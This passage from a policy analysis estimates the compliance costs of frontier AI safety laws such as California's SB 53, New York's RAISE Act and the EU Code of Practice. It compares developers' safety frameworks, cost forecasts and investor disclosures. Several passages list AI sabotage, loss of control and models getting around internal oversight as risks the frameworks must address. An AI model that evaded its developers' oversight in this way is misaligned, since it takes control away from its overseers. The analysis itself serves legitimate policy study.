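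In June 2025, Rinehart used a similar method on RAISE. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a frontier company in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

These numbers are weak evidence, mainly because the models had no records of companies complying with RAISE, which was not yet law. A language model can list the tasks in a bill and attach a reasonable-sounding number of hours to each, but without real timesheets to compare them with, nobody can tell whether those numbers are better than a person's guess. The highest estimate for later years is nearly six times the lowest. Rinehart takes this spread as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be, but it could equally mean that the models' estimates were guesses.

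Rinehart also concludes from his earlier test that official projections may be too optimistic, since the models mostly gave higher numbers. For the BIS rule, however, only Claude's estimate was far higher than the official one. ChatGPT's was about 16 percent lower, and Grok's was 14 percent higher. The three models were also trained on much of the same public text, so their estimates are not independent. Rinehart calls the estimates heroic and does not regard them as definitive.

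The RAISE estimate has two further problems. Rinehart asked for the hours needed to comply, which would include work a company was already doing. The bill he describes also had regular outside audits, whistleblower protections and penalties starting at 5 percent of compute costs, none of which were in the version New York's legislature passed that month. His range is a rough guess at the total work under a stricter bill, so it is a poor forecast of the added cost of the law as amended.

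Rinehart's March article also gives far larger figures, in the billions of dollars, for California's privacy rules. In one official scenario, privacy risk assessments would cost $354 million in the first year, or $6,768 for each of 52,326 businesses. Frontier safety laws cover a handful of companies. Even if ten developers each spent $10 million a year, the total would be $100 million.

### What California's legislature counted

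The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) forecast that enforcement would cost the state's Department of Justice $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, to pay for eight staff and outside consultants. The committee analyzed the July 2025 version of the bill, which still required outside audits from 2030 and had developers report incidents to the attorney general.

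By September, the legislature had removed the audits and moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The later analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), estimated that the office's costs could be in the low millions of dollars a year. The Department of Justice might need a few hundred thousand dollars, depending on how many cases it brought. Neither analysis estimated developers' costs.

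The omission is serious for California because SB 53 doesn't charge developers for the state's work. The forecasts are more useful for New York and Illinois, which do charge developers. If New York's costs matched the $2 million a year that California's Department of Justice had expected to need, the six companies in the earlier example would each pay about $333,000 a year.

### From hours to dollars

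The table converts all forecast hours into dollars at $100.61 an hour, the wage California's privacy assessment used for lawyers. The assessment used $42.67 for compliance officers. The lawyers' rate is probably too high for routine filing and too low for work by AI researchers.

| Forecast | Hours per company | Cost at $100.61 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| BIS rule, from the official total | 333 a year | $34,000 |
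| BIS rule, language models | 280 to 1,140 in the first year | $28,000 to $115,000 |
| RAISE bill, language models, first year | 1,070 to 2,810 | $108,000 to $283,000 |
| RAISE bill, language models, later years | 280 to 1,600 | $28,000 to $161,000 |

The highest figure, 2,810 hours, is a year's work for 1.35 full-time employees, at about 2,080 hours each. At the lawyers' rate, it costs $282,714 before benefits and office space, or 0.06 percent of the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold.

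The comparison with a training budget is rougher because companies rarely publish these budgets. The $282,714 would be 0.14 percent of a $200 million budget, which is near the low end of the estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?*, and 0.03 percent of a $1 billion program.

The result holds even if the wage estimate is far off. Rinehart cites a market rate of $395 an hour for some software engineers. At that rate, 2,810 hours would cost $1.1 million, or 0.22 percent of the revenue threshold. To reach 1 percent of the threshold at the lawyers' rate, a company would need almost 50,000 hours, or about 24 people working full time for a year. Filling in reports could not take that many hours, but an annual outside audit and a large testing program conceivably could.

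Peko Wan, the chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, gave a much higher forecast for the BIS rule. Rinehart reports that Wan told a trade publication the rule could cost companies $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At the lawyers' rate, that would pay for roughly three to four full-time employees to work on a quarterly survey. Rinehart gives no calculation for the figure. Even so, $815,500 is less than 0.2 percent of $500 million.

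### Costs outside the forecasts

All of these forecasts estimate only the cost of the hours people spend writing, testing or filing. Forecasts of 333 or 2,810 hours therefore leave out the largest potential costs of a safety law.

The clearest omission is the cost of delay. The Future Society assumed that nine out of ten of the largest models would fail their first external evaluation, and its forecast includes the second evaluator's fee. But under Article 28b, a model had to comply before it went on the market, so a second evaluation could also have held up a release for another three months.

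Suppose a company with $500 million in yearly revenue expects a new model to raise sales by 10 percent, or $50 million a year. A two-week delay would cost it about $1.9 million in sales, nearly seven times the $282,714 for 2,810 hours of legal work. Lost sales are not the same as lost profit, and some customers would buy later. But a rule that caused even a short delay could easily cost more than all the paperwork.

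The estimates also omit legal exposure. A company with a 10 percent chance of one maximum penalty under California's law faces an expected cost of $100,000, and it may spend more than that on lawyers to avoid the case. Forecasters could not have known such probabilities before the state enforced the law, but they could have included a range.

Management time is harder to measure because employers rarely record it against a particular law. The five extra staff in The Future Society's estimate include operations and legal officers but no executives or directors. Yet someone senior has to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, approve the safety framework and answer for mistakes. In a hypothetical case where ten executives each earn $2 million a year and spend 2 percent of their time on this work, the cost would be $400,000.

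Security upgrades could cost even more. A company that hired ten security engineers at an assumed $400,000 each would spend $4 million a year, more than double The Future Society's entire forecast for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. But the company might have hired some of those engineers without the law.

O'Keefe and Frazier separate administrative costs, such as preparing documents, from substantive costs, such as changing a product to meet a standard. As an example of substantive costs, they cite nuclear plants, where quality requirements account for an estimated 23 percent of concrete costs and 41 percent of steel costs. O'Keefe and Frazier also count opportunity costs, including products that never reach customers. One study they cite found that the EU's privacy law drove about a third of the apps off Google's app store.

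Frontier safety laws might never have effects like these. California's law sets no technical standard comparable to those for nuclear steel. But the examples show why an estimate based on paperwork can be reasonable for a reporting law but badly wrong for a law like SB 1047, which would have banned some releases.

A better forecast would start from what each company already does. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies have committed to and what they already do. A forecaster could use a comparison like this to assign a measure no cost for companies that already follow it and its full cost for the rest, instead of assuming that every company needs five extra staff.

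### Will AI make compliance cheaper?

The forecasts are also based on people doing the compliance work. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems will take over a growing share of it, which they call "automated compliance". They reason that much of what AI safety rules require is done on a computer, that AI agents can do more and more computer work, and that an agent costs less than a lawyer or an engineer. If the rules stay the same, the cost of following them should fall.

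AI could do at least part of several compliance tasks. It can attack another model to look for weaknesses (red-teaming), run standard safety tests, monitor for incidents, draft a transparency report, follow changes in the law and answer a regulator's questions. Some frontier developers already use automated red-teaming.

The law professor Paul Ohm goes further and expects AI to push compliance costs close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier doubt this, because some costs will remain even with very capable AI. Guards still have to protect a data center, and some red-teaming depends on people finding new ways to misuse a model. If a law made developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, AI could not shorten the wait.

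If AI removed 80 percent of the cost of internal evaluation and documentation in The Future Society's forecast for a 10^26 FLOP model, and external evaluation cost the same as before, the total compliance cost would fall from €1.41 million to about €610,000. That is a large cut in the compliance budget but only 0.04 percent of the €1.99 billion investment. Automation works best on these costs, which were already small. It would reduce delays only where testing or writing was holding up the release, and it would do little about a ban.

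Cheaper tools would also reduce what developers would spend on safety even without a law. If a company's ordinary testing and its legally required testing both become 80 percent cheaper, the cost the law adds also falls, but the company still has to do the same extra work. Because of California's ban on false statements, the company will still want someone to check what the AI has written before it goes to the state.

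O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", which would keep a law from taking effect until tools could do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a ban on exporting the weights of models that could help untrained people to engineer a pathogen. The ban would begin only after the government had found an automated test that cost no more than $10,000 per model and was wrong at most 1 percent of the time in either direction.

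This would cap the cost for every regulated company, whereas a compute or revenue threshold only ensures that the companies paying are rich. It would also give AI companies a reason to build the tools. But risky models might arrive before the tools do, and then no rule would be in force when one was most needed. Governments would also have to measure how much a tool actually saves, which O'Keefe and Frazier expect to be difficult.

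They suggest that regulators could treat proper use of an approved tool as evidence of compliance, for example by inspecting its users less often or presuming they had followed the rules. That would reduce legal exposure, one of the costs missing from the forecasts. But cheaper testing may lead regulators to expect more of it. The EU Code often requires state-of-the-art methods, so when a test that once took a month takes a day, developers may have to run many more.

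## What developers published and changed to comply

The forecasts had to assume how much new work each law would create. Since late 2025, several developers have published the documents they use to comply. Comparing these with the companies' earlier safety frameworks shows which promises were new, though not what they cost. A company that only retitled its old framework probably spent little beyond lawyers' time, while one that promised to test for a risk it had never tested for may have had to build a team.

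### The frameworks developers already had

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated in the month before SB 53 took effect, compares 12 voluntary frameworks. The first dates from September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more later made the same commitment.

METR looks for nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, conditions for halting a release and a testing schedule. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all nine. xAI had six and lacked conditions for halting development, a testing schedule and a commitment to draw out a model's full ability in tests.

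Most of the nine elements overlap with the ten topics in SB 53. The main SB 53 topics they don't cover are responding to incidents and managing risks from a developer's own use of its models, so these are the most likely to require new work.

METR records only whether an element is present, however, so a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent. Phrases such as "may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. Two researchers scored first, and two others checked their scores.

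Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft 18 and xAI 16. The median for all 12 companies was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

The criteria behind these scores come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the scores do not measure legal compliance. But a few of the criteria closely match the EU Code. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described a position like an executive risk officer in detail. Under the Code, a large company should normally have both. For most signatories, adding these roles may be the biggest organizational change, unless they already had them and didn't say so.

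### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply.

Anthropic already had a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and kept it separate from the compliance framework it uses for SB 53 and other legal requirements. The RSP describes what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

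The two documents cover similar risks. The May 2025 version of the RSP covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber operations, and AI systems that do AI research on their own. It set two thresholds for these weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such a weapon, and the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately funded state program. Each threshold required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place.

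The compliance framework covers the same weapons and cyberattacks, also in tiers. Its third area is sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them, which is broader than the automated research covered in the RSP. SB 53 lists loss of control as a catastrophic risk and requires frameworks to address models that get around oversight inside the company, so the law probably affected this part more than the part on weapons.

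The compliance framework also explains how Anthropic protects model weights, which the RSP already covered, and how it responds to safety incidents. Anthropic surely had some way of handling incidents before, but it now had to decide which ones to report to California and report them within 15 days. The reports that SB 53 requires with each release were a smaller change, since Anthropic was already publishing detailed system cards.

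Anthropic describes much of the framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. But it endorsed SB 53 on the grounds that the law would formalize what it and many other developers already did, and a law's supporters want compliance to look easy. Stelling and colleagues provide some independent support for Anthropic's description, because they chose to score the RSP instead of the framework on the grounds that the RSP was more comprehensive. If the legal document covers less than the voluntary one, SB 53 probably did not require much additional safety work from Anthropic.

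If eight people, including lawyers, policy staff and researchers, each spent 40 working days on the new framework and the procedures behind it, the work would take 320 person-days and cost $640,000 at an assumed $2,000 a day. Three times that amount would still be under $2 million. Annual reviews of the framework and quarterly summaries on internal use would add to the cost.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft added

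OpenAI also kept its voluntary Preparedness Framework and wrote a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It published the second document in May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. This document serves as the company's SB 53 framework and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

Some of the new document reuses old text under new labels. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model's biological and chemical capabilities are "High" if the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. The new document uses almost the same definition for Tier 2 and the old definition of "Critical" for Tier 3.

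The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The new document adds harmful manipulation and a wider category of loss of control, so it covers all four of the Code's mandatory risks. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, defines no tiers for it, and prefers monitoring for it after release to testing for it beforehand. Adding manipulation may therefore have cost OpenAI very little so far.

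An Irish subsidiary of OpenAI is now responsible for complying with the EU Code. Its board oversees systemic risk, so its directors need information about every covered model. OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, as the Code requires. The document states only that OpenAI "may" seek input from independent experts, while the Code requires outside evaluators unless an exception applies. The full version that goes to the AI Office could contain a firmer commitment.

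Google DeepMind had less to add because its September 2025 framework already covered manipulation and misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It was the only one of the 12 frameworks to include all four risk areas that Stelling and colleagues looked for. Its weakness was governance, where it scored 12 percent. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found it unclear which body inside the company could stop a release independently of its executives.

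Meta's July 2025 framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. By mid-2026 it also covered loss of control and described in more detail how the company identifies risks. SB 53 covers loss of control, so Meta would have struggled to comply without this addition.

Microsoft's voluntary framework covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, which roughly match the risks in SB 53. Microsoft would have to add manipulation to the risks it covers to follow the EU Code.

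### How xAI's framework changed

Of these companies, xAI had the most left to do. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework that applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop, and promised an update within three months. It published the update six months later, on August 20, 2025, less than three weeks after the EU's duties for new models began to apply. xAI published its first model card at about the same time, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

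On December 30, 2025, xAI renamed the framework, stated that it complied with SB 53 and added the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The sentence describing the framework's scope and the limit on dishonesty are nearly the same as in the August version. Under that limit, xAI would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Judging by these passages, complying with SB 53 mostly required xAI to edit its existing framework.

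The rewrite of June 30, 2026 went much further. It now covers the four risks in the EU Code and commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year (xAI, 2026). It also adds a yearly review of which attackers xAI's security must withstand and a commitment to report incidents to the authorities by the legal deadlines.

These documents may not have taken long to write. Two consecutive sentences in xAI's document, on how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, are identical to sentences in the framework OpenAI had published a month earlier. One company may have copied the other, or both may have used a common source. METR's free sample framework was also available. One of the shared sentences refers to reviewing "the risk tiers" for each risk, but the sections on risk in xAI's document don't define any tiers.

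Doing what the document describes would cost much more. The Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, based on evidence up to June 3, 2026. If that is right, xAI is close to the hypothetical developer B, which had to raise its spending to the level of its more careful rival. The testing in the earlier example based on the EU Code would cost $800,000 per model, and xAI would first have to hire many of the testers.

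| Company | Risks covered before SB 53 applied | Main additions or gaps | Mostly relabelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons, cyber, automated AI research | Sabotage and loss of control; reporting to the state | Yes |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber, self-improvement | Manipulation; wider loss of control; Irish board | Partly |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Clear authority to stop a release still missing | Yes, for the risks covered |
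| Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological weapons | Loss of control; more detail on identifying risks | Partly |
| Microsoft | Weapons, cyber, advanced autonomy | Manipulation missing, though only the EU Code requires it | Little to add for SB 53 |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Manipulation; yearly assessment; security goal | Yes in December 2025, no in June 2026 |

### Companies that still had no framework

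By June 2026, the laws had not led any of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index to start publishing a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published theirs before SB 53 applied. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral still had no public framework.

Of these four developers, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) broke the Seoul commitment to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues list them among six signatories that never published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the commitment.

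A company without a framework may still be complying with the law, because SB 53 requires one only from large frontier developers. Alibaba easily meets the revenue threshold, so whether it needs a framework depends on how much compute it uses to train its models. Mistral, which is based in France, would come under the stricter EU duties if it had a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Even then, it could send its framework to the AI Office without publishing the full text.

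The Future of Life Institute attributes much of the Chinese companies' ratings to Chinese regulation rather than to their voluntary choices. The effect of an American or European law on these companies would therefore have to be measured against what China already requires of them.

The smaller developers that do have frameworks, such as Magic and Cohere, published them voluntarily. Cohere's framework scored 8 percent, the lowest of the 12. The revenue test may exempt such companies from the state laws' requirement to have a framework, so the laws gave them little reason to write a better one.

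### Grades after the laws took effect

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest attempt to grade developers since SB 53 took effect. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using public documents and survey answers. On the four indicators that concern safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

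The reviewers found that the five companies had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The companies received little credit for the longer documents. Since the previous edition in December 2025, only Meta's overall grade had risen, while OpenAI's and xAI's had fallen and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's had stayed the same, though these grades cover far more than frameworks, including the military use of AI.

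The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and one of the seven reviewers leads Encode, a group that supported SB 1047. Both facts are reasons for caution about the letter grades, but they matter less for factual findings, such as whether a company has published a framework.

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had already found some of the gaps. It reported that xAI did not specify what it would do when a model crossed a threshold, and that decision-making authority at Meta was unclear.

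Grading legal compliance would require checking each duty separately. The Future of Life Institute (2025) came closest to this, with tables that set passages from five companies' frameworks next to the matching measures in the EU Code. The frameworks all date from before October 2025, so the tables show what the companies still had to change, but not how much they changed afterwards.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) grades the documents that accompany models and bases 60 percent of the score on safety evaluation, critical risks and data. It draws on Annex IV of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems; general-purpose models fall under Annex XI. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* grades SB 53 itself against ten principles. It rates the law as partly aligned with three, vague on five and silent on two, and concludes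 that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". If that is right, a company can comply with SB 53 without changing much.

In November 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect, California still had to decide how detailed frameworks must be and which companies the law should cover, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues. Developers have so far had to base their documents on guesses about what California will accept. The report also finds that some risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed, such as models breaking into outside databases, are now documented, and that California needs more capacity to evaluate models. One contributor has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, both of which have a stake in these decisions.

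There is also little outside evidence on whether developers follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three reasons: most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists.

### Did developers act early because they expected a law?

Some of what companies did before the law applied was probably preparation for it, but the comparison so far treats all of it as something they would have done anyway. Companies follow legislation closely, and building up a safety team over two years is cheaper than doing it in the last month.

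The dates fit this explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind all issued new versions of their frameworks between April and September 2025. The EU published its Code in July, the EU's duties for developers began to apply in August, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework two months after the Code made it a mandatory risk. In a comparison that starts on January 1, 2026, all of these changes count as voluntary.

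A hypothetical developer spends $3 million on safety assessments in 2023, $8 million in 2025 and $8.5 million in 2026, the first year of the law. Comparing 2026 with 2025 puts the law's incremental cost at $500,000. That is correct if customers demanded all of the earlier increase, but the true figure is $5.5 million if the developer would have stayed at $3 million had no law been coming. Readers couldn't tell which was the case from the developer's published frameworks.

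Some of the early work had causes other than the laws. Anthropic published its first RSP in 2023, two years before SB 53 passed, although the EU was already negotiating the AI Act by then. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and 12 of the 20 companies that made them had published frameworks by the end of 2025. This suggests that promises to governments and concern for reputation were enough to get many developers to publish. But the companies knew when they signed that governments could also pass laws.

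The comparison can also overstate a law's cost, because models improved at the same time. In December 2025, xAI reported that its models were less capable at cyberattacks than a human professional, and it relied on training them to refuse harmful requests. Six months later, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it listed tests, filters and monitoring as safeguards. The EU Code requires such safeguards, but a company whose models had become more dangerous might have added them anyway.

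### Weaker promises

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. xAI is the clearest case of a company removing a specific promise from a binding framework. Its December 2025 version allowed the release of a model only if the model stayed within a numerical limit on dishonesty and answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Anyone with the test results could have checked whether xAI had met these conditions. The risk sections of the June 2026 version contain neither number and refer only to unspecified acceptance criteria.

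The loss may be smaller than it looks. AI Lab Watch had argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. xAI had also removed thresholds before SB 53 became law, when the August version of its framework left out specific capability thresholds from the February 2025 draft. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyberattack thresholds.

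In December 2025, Anthropic chose to comply with SB 53 through a framework that was separate from its RSP and less comprehensive. Promises that appear only in the RSP are therefore not binding as part of that framework. When Anthropic released version 3 of the RSP in February 2026, the Future of Life Institute criticized it for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development, but the revision did not reduce Anthropic's duties under the framework. Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not abandon their commitments "quietly". It changed the RSP openly, and the law did not prevent the change.

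OpenAI later separated its SB 53 framework from its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused it of breaking commitments in the Preparedness Framework that had become binding under SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Three months later it published the separate SB 53 framework. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model's capabilities are "Critical". The new document uses similar definitions but attaches no particular safeguard to any tier. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so its practice may not have changed, but its legal commitment is looser.

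The law does not explain all of these changes. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger limit. Some made the promise depend on what their competitors do. A company would add that condition because it worried about falling behind, since it could reduce the risk of fines simply by using vaguer language. Fear of penalties explains even less in Anthropic's case, because the weakened promise was in a document it treats as voluntary.

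A law that leads a company to promise less can have a negative incremental cost. Suppose a developer had planned to spend $2 million on outside tests of each new model. Its lawyers advise against making that a binding promise, so it removes the promise from its framework and later cancels the tests. If it releases one model that year and spends $600,000 on compliance, the law has saved it $1.4 million.

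## What developers told legislators and investors about cost

A developer could settle much of the argument over cost by publishing what it spends on compliance. Companies mostly discuss that cost when they want something, such as a weaker bill or an investor's money. Their statements to investors deserve more weight than their letters to legislators, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. A company's later actions are often better evidence than either.

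### Anthropic's warnings to investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, which requires a company to describe its business and risks in a prospectus. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic states that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against the responsible development of AI. It would therefore spend something on safety even without AI laws, and that spending is not an incremental cost of those laws.

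Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the rules it campaigns for could increase its "compliance burdens", limit what it can develop or deploy, affect when it releases new models and slow its growth. Anthropic added that regulators have used its disclosures to scrutinize it more closely than less transparent competitors. A transparency law should reduce this disadvantage, because rivals have to disclose too. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, cites a further warning that strict Western rules could let competitors in less regulated regions develop products faster.

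None of these passages gives a dollar amount for the cost of compliance. The most concrete loss of business that Zhou reports came from the June 2026 export order, not from a frontier safety law.

Anthropic's third amendment to its prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated November 17. The first amendment added third-quarter results, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes them in detail. Anthropic had revenue of $16,956 million and an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. It also reported about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing.

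Compliance could be expensive by ordinary standards and still be too small to mention beside sums like these. A hypothetical bill of $10 million a quarter would be 0.06 percent of revenue. Anthropic rounded its short-term computing costs to the nearest $100 million, so the rounding error could be up to $50 million, five times that bill. The lack of a compliance figure makes a cost of billions unlikely, but it is consistent with either $1 million or $100 million.

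### Why companies list every risk but few amounts

US securities law lets investors sue if a prospectus omits a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. Adding another warning takes little effort and helps the company defend itself if the warning comes true. A forecast is riskier, because shareholders could sue a company that predicted $5 million of compliance costs and then spent $50 million. Lawyers therefore usually prefer to say that compliance "could" be expensive.

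Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Besides regulation, Anthropic lists a dispute with the Pentagon, existential risks to humanity and the possibility that no insurer could cover an AI catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Because the list is so broad, the inclusion of regulation is little evidence that Anthropic considers it expensive.

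Anthropic may also have preferred to keep safety costs vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers much of the text boilerplate and thinks the company plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Even a company that wanted to give a figure would struggle to calculate one, because the same team may test a model for customers, the company's own policy and several governments. In the first amendment to its S-1, for example, Anthropic warned that AI might soon speed up its research enough to cross a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy is voluntary, so spending it triggers is hard to attribute to a law.

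Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta gave similar warnings in their annual reports for 2024. They told investors that new AI laws could raise their costs or create legal liability, but they gave no figure for compliance either. The missing figure is even less informative than in Anthropic's case because these companies are so large. Meta, the smallest of the three, had revenue of about $165 billion that year, so a compliance bill of $100 million would have been 0.06 percent of its revenue.

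### What opponents of the bills predicted

Companies were much less cautious when they wrote to legislators. In August 2024, OpenAI told Senator Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, since it applied to any company doing business in the state, and that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision.

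Meta, which published the weights of its main models, argued more specifically that the bill would discourage open releases by making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against the bill, mainly on behalf of startups and open-source developers. Both had money at stake, but they could cite a real provision, the bill's treatment of modified copies.

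Anthropic was a public opponent of SB 1047, as Lansing describes it, in July 2024, when it asked for major changes. After the legislature made some of them, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. He was considering benefits to society as well as costs to his company, so the letter shows only that Anthropic did not consider the costs prohibitive.

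The AI Alliance (2025), an open-source group that Meta and IBM launched, called the RAISE bill's duties "unworkable" in a letter of June 10, 2025, two days before the bill passed. The group argued that developers could not foresee every use of an open model and that the law would in effect ban large open models in New York, leaving companies there to pay for closed models or use outdated ones. It also dismissed the safety protocol as busy work.

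Most of that letter concerns liability and lost products. The bill limited a developer's responsibility for misuse to reasonably foreseeable cases, but the AI Alliance considered such limits untested. Hochul's amendments later removed the ban on unreasonable risk, so the prediction of a de facto ban has little relevance to the law that applies from January 2027.

The largest numbers in the debate were estimates for a different kind of law. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited a projection of up to 713,000 lost jobs and $53.7 billion in lost output by 2030, a few lines before criticizing New York's bill. The projection extends the expected effects of a Colorado AI law to the whole country. It assumes lower productivity across the economy, whereas a frontier safety law regulates a handful of developers.

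### Anthropic's support for SB 53

Anthropic claimed that SB 53 would formalize what developers already did, which is easier to believe about Anthropic than about its rivals. A company with a large safety program, like the hypothetical developer A, gains when a law makes its competitors spend more. Anthropic also asked for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that would apply only to the largest developers.

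In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. If so, the cost of SB 53 could start near zero and rise later. For example, a company that would have dropped its risk assessments in 2028 without the law bears no extra cost for them until that year.

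Anthropic has since asked states for stricter rules. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems. The company probably would not have asked for stricter rules if it had found SB 53 burdensome.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts it was better than passing nothing. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft put some of the company's published ideas into legal language and left out others the company would like to see in law. Anthropic wants stricter rules in some form, but it would also have accepted a deal that removed some existing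 ones.

### How the sponsors of RAISE replied

Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE in the New York Assembly, told Tech Brew (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone*) that he sent drafts to all the major developers starting in August 2024 and received several rounds of edits. He called the bill light-touch because it let companies design their own safety plans. Bores was running for Congress partly on his AI work, so he had a reason to make the bill sound reasonable.

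Bores's main argument was that a legal minimum would stop competitors from undercutting each other on safety. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he gives the example of one company that tests a model for six months while its rival tests for three and launches first.

A law that required six months of testing would cost the faster company three months of sales, which is not a light burden. RAISE set no minimum testing time, so it might not have changed that company's schedule at all. The bill could not both slow the company down and cost it little.

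Bores also pointed to New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies, which took effect in 2017 without driving Wall Street out of the state. This is a fair answer to the prediction that developers would leave, but it doesn't show that the rules were cheap, because a bank may accept high compliance costs to stay in New York.

In *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, the bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had just signed the EU's Code of Practice. They concluded that it had always been a lie to call safeguards like those in their bill impossible or bad for business.

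### Who signed the Code of Practice

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all three chapters of the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

These signatures are strong evidence against the claim that compliance was "impossible". They are weaker evidence about expense, because the AI Act bound the companies whether or not they signed, and the Code may have been the cheaper way to comply. Still, a company that follows the Code has already done most of the work that RAISE would have required, which lowers the added cost of the New York law.

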